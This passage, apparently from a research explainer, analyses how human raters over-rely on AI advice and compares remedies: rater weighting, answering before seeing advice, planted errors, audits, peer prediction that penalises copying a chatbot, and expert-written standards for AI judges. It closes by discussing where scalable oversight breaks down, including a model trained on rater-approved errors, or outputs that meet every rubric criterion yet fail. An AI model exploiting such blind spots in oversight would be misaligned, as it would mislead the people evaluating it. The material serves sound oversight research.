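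### Weighting by what raters do when the AI is wrong

If the company knows what the AI advised, it can count the advice as one vote and add a weight for each rater's response. At 85% accuracy, the AI's vote has a weight of 1.73. A rater adds ln[q1/(1 − q0)] in favour of the advice if she accepts it and ln[q0/(1 − q1)] against it if she rejects it, where q1 is her accuracy when the AI is right and q0 is her correction rate.

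| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Weight when accepting the AI's answer | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Weight when rejecting it | 1.86 | 1.61 |

A novice's agreement with the AI is almost no evidence that the AI is right, because the novice would probably have agreed either way. But novices rarely reject correct advice, so a novice's objection is nearly as informative as an expert's.

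Suppose the expert rejects the AI's answer and two novices accept it. The total is 1.73 + 0.13 + 0.13 − 1.86 = 0.13 in favour of the AI, which gives it about a 53% chance of being right, compared with 84% under ordinary weights. The expert is still narrowly outweighed, but the item is close enough to a coin toss to be worth sending to another expert. If the second expert also rejects the AI's answer, its chance of being right falls to 15%. This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent given whether the AI was right, so it overstates the value of a second expert who tends to misjudge the same items as the first.

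The drawback is that the company needs many known AI errors. Estimating one expert's correction rate to within ten percentage points takes about 95. To encounter that many in ordinary items, she would have to review about 630 items if the AI is 85% accurate, and about 9,500 if it is 99% accurate. At three minutes per item and $200 an hour, that costs roughly $6,300 in the first case and $95,000 in the second, before the cost of the reference answers.

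Most companies would have to estimate correction rates for groups, such as all cardiologists, and adjust them only slightly for individuals. They can also save time by collecting known errors and reusing them, as long as raters don't share the answers.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another way to limit the assistant's influence is to ask raters for an answer before showing them any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Shi and colleagues suggest it as a remedy for the lower correction rates in their trial but have not tested it.

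Even if raters still change their minds too readily, the company now has both answers, so it can see how often each rater gives up a correct answer and can use the first answers as independent votes. In the invented example, where the expert is right 80% of the time unaided and the novice 60%, majority votes by five people would compare as follows.

| Panel of five | First answers | Answers after AI advice |
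|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Novices | 68.3% | 85.4% |

Advice makes each expert more accurate but the panel of experts less accurate, because the experts come to share the AI's mistakes. The novices start out so inaccurate that advice helps them anyway. Real experts' first answers would not be fully independent, so their advantage could be smaller or disappear.

The main drawback of having raters answer before they see AI advice is the extra time, since they must first do the whole task without help. Raters may also stick to their first answer when the advice is right. The method depends on that first answer being the rater's own. Someone with a chatbot open in another window can copy it from there, and the company will then mistake it for an independent vote.

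### Planted errors as a routine check

Researchers have measured over-reliance by deliberately giving people wrong advice, as in the mammography and teaching-video experiments. A company could do this continuously by mixing into ordinary work some items that have known answers and deliberately wrong advice. A rater who judges 100 items a day, five of them with planted errors, would take 19 working days to see the 95 errors needed to estimate roughly how often she corrects them.

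Each planted error takes up a rater's time on an item whose answer the company already has. Raters who learn about the practice may also become more suspicious of all advice, which would raise their correction rates but make them reject more correct answers. The company should therefore also track accuracy on correct advice. Telling raters in advance that some advice will be wrong is fairer than deceiving them, and might help by making them check more carefully.

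Planted errors need to resemble the assistant's real ones. A rater might notice a reversed verdict that contradicts the explanation below it, but still accept a fluent argument based on a misread source. The assistant's past mistakes are probably the best test material, but they are also the hardest to collect because someone must have caught them first.

### Unaided audits

A company can also have people rejudge a random sample of finished items without AI. The sample has to include items on which everyone agreed, since the raters may all have copied the same error from the assistant.

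If reliable auditors check 300 agreed labels and find no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all agreed labels are wrong. At three minutes per label, the audit takes 15 hours and costs $3,000 at $200 an hour.

Reliable auditors are hard to find. An expert who is right 80% of the time without AI would disagree with about 60 of 300 correct labels. The company would need several experts to judge each item separately and then discuss their differences, which multiplies the cost. It may also need to watch them work, since auditors have the same reasons as other raters to consult a chatbot.

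The company can also use audits to check whether raters are losing the ability to judge alone, by having the same people rate some items with the assistant and similar ones without it.

### Rewarding information that the AI did not supply

Peer prediction scores raters by how well their answers predict other raters' answers, so it needs no reference answers. In its simplest form, it rewards agreement, so raters could score well by copying the same chatbot. Zhang and colleagues developed a version that rewards only the agreement that the AI's answer can't explain.

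The company gets its own AI labels for the items and groups items with the same label. Within each group, the score is how often two raters agree on the same item minus how often one rater's answer matches the other's answer to a different item.

Suppose the AI labels 100 sentences "accurate". Two honest raters each mark 20 of them "inaccurate", and 12 of those are the same sentences, so the raters agree on 84 of the 100. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 68. Each rater's score is the difference between the two rates, 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16. A copier who marks all 100 "accurate" agrees with an honest rater 80% of the time when their answers are compared on the same sentence, and also 80% of the time when they are compared on different sentences, so the copier scores zero.

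Zhang and colleagues tested the method on labels from people who had judged social media comments or chosen between chatbot answers. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

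| Task | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method's advantage was greatest for chatbot preferences, the task most relevant to AI training. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds for that task, Dawid–Skene scored 0.41 or lower, which means it ranked cheaters above honest raters. Dawid–Skene often did better than the new method when none of the cheaters used AI.

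These cheaters were easier to catch than many real ones would be, because they copied every answer and the researchers' labels came from the same model. The method's guarantee covers raters who, on each item, either do the work or copy the AI. It doesn't cover raters who form an opinion and then blend it with the AI's, unless the company's labels account for nearly everything that raters' AI answers have in common. In the tests, the labels didn't do this, even when all the answers came from the same model. A rater who honestly considers an assistant's advice is closer to the blending case.

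Even so, the method ranks the invented expert and novice in the right order, which Dawid–Skene does not. The expert would score about 0.012 when paired with a novice, while a novice paired with another novice would score about 0.004. Both scores are tiny because everyone usually agrees with the AI. Telling the expert and novice apart reliably would take roughly 3,000 shared items if each had one partner. The expert would score about 0.037 when paired with another expert, because a correction earns credit only when someone else makes it too. A specialist who catches errors that nobody else sees would therefore get little reward.

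The same idea can extend to written answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train AI models, by measuring how much better one model predicts a second model's answer after seeing a third's. Applying this to people's critiques would avoid the need for multiple-choice labels, but the scores would depend on what the predicting model misses.

### When assisted novices are good enough

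Experts' extra corrections are not always worth the cost. If each item takes three minutes, and an expert earns $200 an hour and a novice $20, rating 1,000 items costs $10,000 with the expert and $1,000 with the novice. The expert catches 45 more AI errors for the extra $9,000, but also wrongly rejects 34 more correct answers. If rechecking each wrongly rejected answer costs $10, the expert is worth hiring only when a missed error costs more than about $208.

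A mislabelled product review probably costs much less than that, and a wrong drug dose could cost far more. The average matters less if a few errors are disastrous, because the company may not know in advance which items those errors will affect.

Novices are also a better choice when they can check the evidence themselves, as raters could with the quotations in DeepMind's fact-checking trial. If good evidence raised the novice's correction rate from 15% to 40%, and nothing else changed, the expert would catch only 7.5 more errors per 1,000 items. The expert's fee would then be worth paying only if a missed error cost at least about $1,245.

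A compromise is to have three novices rate every item and call in an expert if any of them disagrees with the AI. In the invented example, the expert would see 132 of the 1,000 items, including 58 of the AI's 150 errors. She would not see the other 92 errors, because all three novices accepted them. This approach would cost about $4,300, less than half as much as having her rate everything.

### Moving experts to standards and reference answers

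Experts can write the standards for rating outputs, and reference answers to test whether others apply them correctly, instead of rating outputs one at a time. Goldfarb and colleagues (October 2026) tried this with AI judges that rated chatbots' answers about the news.

The researchers began by interviewing senior practitioners about specific AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. The interviews covered several subjects and took several hundred hours in total. A small team turned them into written standards, which other experts used to label answers. The researchers then adjusted an AI judge until its labels matched the experts' as closely as they could get them. They did not change the standards to suit the judge.

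Two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted the sources that chatbots cited into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Their agreement on new items was high (alpha = 0.83). They agreed less on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) and on which way a biased answer leaned (0.65). The last figure was below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The AI judge's F1 score against the experts' settled labels was 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality.

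The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to design their own judges of source quality without expert guidance. The table compares these judges with the expert-guided judge, which ran on Claude Code. Kappa measures agreement with the experts about which sources were bad. The average error is in points on a 100-point scale for the quality of an answer's sources.

| Judge | Kappa for bad sources | Average error |
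|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with expert guidance | 0.79 | 12.8 |
| Claude Code alone | 0.03 | 28.9 |
| Codex alone | 0.30 | 27.6 |

The comparison exaggerates the value of expertise itself. The experts' definition of a bad source included state-controlled outlets and outlets writing outside their main field. The unguided agents had a short task description, no labelled examples and one chance to revise, so part of their failure came from not having the experts' definition. A fairer comparison would give the agents standards and labels produced by careful non-experts. Even with expert guidance, the judge's ratings of whole answers correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which sells this kind of evaluation.

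The approach still makes efficient use of experts' time, because clarifying a standard can improve thousands of labels, while rating an item improves only one. Written standards also give novices a firmer basis for checking an assistant's verdict. But Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might set different standards, and that each new subject needs its own experts and rules. If those experts use AI to draft the standards or settle the reference answers, the AI's mistakes could become part of the test meant to catch them.

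### Effects on scalable oversight

These choices matter more when a developer trains the next model on the ratings, because the model can learn to repeat errors that raters approved. In the invented example, a majority vote of three assisted novices approves 94% of the AI's errors, so a model trained on those votes would learn to repeat nearly all of them. A majority vote of three assisted experts would approve 57%.

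Rubrics written by experts are most useful while experts can still tell good work from bad. A more capable model's output might meet every criterion and still fail in a way that none of the experts had imagined. A novice or an AI judge applying the rubric would pass that output. Developers would need people to keep examining outputs without the rubric to find what it misses.

Tests that use planted errors or known AI mistakes have a similar limit, because somebody has to know the right answer. They can show whether people resist errors that experts already understand, but developers would have to assume that the same people would also resist subtler ones. Unaided audits and first answers don't require known answers. However, they become less informative as the work gets harder, because an unaided rater who can only guess adds nothing to a vote.

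Peer prediction looks more promising for that situation because, even when nobody has the answer, it can measure whether people know something the AI doesn't. But it can't give raters that knowledge, and if they have nothing to add to the AI's answer, honest raters and copiers will all score about zero. Shi and colleagues argue that future assistants should instead give people evidence, tests and smaller questions they can check for themselves. A developer could use peer prediction to check whether such an assistant works, because raters who understood more would begin to agree with each other on items where they rejected the AI's answer.
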